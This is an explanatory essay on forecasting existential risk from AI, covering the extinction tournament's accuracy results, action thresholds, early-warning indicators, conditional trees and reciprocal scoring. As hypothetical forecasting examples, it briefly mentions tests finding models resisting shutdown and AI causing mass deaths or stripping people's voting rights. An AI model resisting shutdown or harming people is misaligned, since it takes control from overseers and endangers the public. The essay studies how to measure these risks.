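Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Observers could never confirm such a loss, however long they waited, because humanity might still recover later. The tournament avoided this problem by defining extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

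The argument is convincing only if the rival views predict the same events until the catastrophe, and often they don't. If one view implies a 60% chance that tests will find models resisting shutdown by a certain date and the other implies 10%, such a finding multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by six. Both sides would have to state those figures before the tests; otherwise either could claim afterwards to have expected the result.

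### When a range is enough

A threshold is useful even without a precise probability if every plausible value lies on the same side of it. The table compares the tournament's estimates with three thresholds. The first two are the invented figures used earlier for a reporting rule and a long halt.

| Threshold p* | Middle half of AI experts (0.25% to 12%) | Middle half of superforecasters (about 0% to 1%) |
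|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Act | Depends on the estimate |
| 9% | Depends on the estimate | Don't act |
| 20% | Don't act | Don't act |

Someone who takes the experts' range of 0.25% to 12% seriously can support the reporting rule and reject a measure with a threshold of 20% without narrowing that range. They need a better estimate only to decide on the halt. The superforecasters' range is low enough to reject the halt, but it extends down to almost zero, so it doesn't show whether the reporting rule is justified.

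Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense under many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such a policy has a p* of zero or less. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit and saves 1.5 units by preventing ordinary accidents would be worthwhile no matter how small the chance of extinction.

One reader of the essay replied that an uncertain risk could be high as well as low, so governments should also check that their policies would be good if it is high. A rule that is better than nothing whatever the risk could still be much worse than a halt if the risk is 40%. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That judgment compares two extinction probabilities, which they have argued nobody can estimate reliably.

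Another reader pointed out that companies make AI controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what the risk would be without any precautions. But for p* we need only the risk without the measure under discussion. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking for one forecast with no change in policy and another that assumes governments adopt the measure immediately, with everything else the same. This stops forecasters from reasoning that a government would adopt the measure only if the world were already in trouble.

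### Accuracy on questions with answers

Nobody can be scored on forecasts of extinction, so the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament scored participants on questions that would be answered sooner. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that 38 of the questions had known outcomes by the middle of 2025. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI.

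Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula.

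The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Gilbert found the same problem in the tornado forecasts of 1884.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
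| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The first three are standard tests of language models. Rapid improvement in the same kind of model drove all four results, so they are far from independent. They therefore favour the experts' forecasts by much less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that independent results would give.

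All four are also cases in which AI advanced further than most participants expected. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have done well on them without being able to tell fast-moving technologies from slow ones. The climate questions suggest that this may be part of the explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. However, the climate experts and AI experts are different people, so this is only a hint.

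Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A weak link could still exist, because luck affects scores on 38 questions and tends to obscure it. For now, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy provides limited evidence about whose estimates of long-run risk to believe.

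The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters'. They based it on past research in which forecasting specialists did better than subject experts. In this tournament the superforecasters had no overall advantage, and they did worse on AI progress. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

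### Early-warning indicators and conditional trees

Another substitute is to forecast events that might come before a catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want indicators that are closely related to the long-run danger but not to one another, so that each adds something new. An indicator should also be reasonably likely to happen. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that watching for it would rarely teach us anything. A small naval clash in the South China Sea is much more likely but would barely affect the risk. The best indicators fall between these two examples, both in how likely they are and in how much they would change the risk.

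With enough indicators, researchers could measure how well a forecaster distinguishes those that will happen from those that won't. But they couldn't measure how well the indicators themselves distinguish a world heading for extinction from a safe one, because that would require knowing how often each indicator appeared before past extinctions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that no one yet knows how quickly the predictive links fade with time, and that they have no objective way to check whether experts have chosen good indicators.

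A conditional tree makes those links explicit. It begins with an event that may happen in the next few years, asks how likely later events are if it does or doesn't happen, and continues to the catastrophe. In an illustrative tree, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. If the first question is instead whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, the chance of that growth is 15% either way, so the question doesn't help to forecast it.

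Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rate questions by an "evidence ratio". Apart from a small constant in the denominator, it is

evidence ratio = |average forecast if the event happens − average forecast if it doesn't| / average standard deviation among forecasters

If forecasters' answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on both branches, the programming test would have a ratio of about 3.5. Like d′, this ratio is the distance between two averages divided by a spread, but the spread here is disagreement among forecasters, whereas in d′ it is noise in the evidence. A high ratio therefore shows that forecasters agree a question matters, though they could all be wrong.

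In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, mostly for about an hour each, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's estimate a lot.

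Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. On average, the answer would resolve 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. Another informative question was whether AI systems would take away people's rights on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

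These scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. An astrologer who expects an eclipse to change his forecasts would give eclipses a high value of information. The sample was also tiny, and some of the forecasts took less than a minute. From 2030, McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would, but this can show only whether the forecasters are consistent.

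An indicator is useful for a decision only if it could move someone's risk estimate across a threshold for action. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1% and gives an indicator a 10% chance of appearing. She says that her estimate would rise to 5.5% if it appeared and fall to 0.5% if it didn't. She should act on a measure with a threshold (p*) of 2% only if the indicator appears, and she can say so in advance. The most informative indicator in the AI study, that AI has caused large-scale deaths, is a poor trigger because many measures may work less well or come too late by then.

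### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and his colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasters before anyone knows the answer to a question. Organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into separate groups, and each person tries to predict the median forecast of another group. The organisers can score them as soon as everyone has answered, even when the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

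The danger is that forecasters will agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and that anyone who did it would reach the same number, each person does best by doing it too.

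To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the near future, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that its forecasts would be scored against what happened, another that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

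| Basis for the score | Best guess | Range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Trying to match superforecasters worked as well as trying to match reality for best guesses, but slightly less well when people also had to say how high or low the answer might be. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants in this experiment were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other's, and that nobody knows whether the method works as well in other settings. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predict how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, but nobody could observe what would have happened under policies that governments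 didn't adopt.

Reciprocal scoring works in the experiment because everyone knows roughly how the weather and oil prices behave, so a good forecast of the panel's answer is also a good forecast of the outcome. For extinction, a shared error could go unnoticed. If the true risk is 1% and both groups believe it is 10%, everyone who answers 10% gets a perfect score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore call it a "silver standard" and concede that agreement doesn't guarantee truth.

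It can also give forecasters a reason to hide what they know. A forecaster with private evidence that the risk is 30% does better to report 10% if she expects the other group to miss that evidence. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A large group helps when the evidence is an obscure article, but not when it is an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

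Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt is possible for AI extinction. They also expect future participants to start from the tournament's published medians. Estimates could then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

The result also depends on which group the forecasters are asked to predict. In the tournament, a forecaster could have received a perfect score by answering 3% for extinction if asked to predict the AI experts' median, or 0.38% if asked to predict the superforecasters' median.
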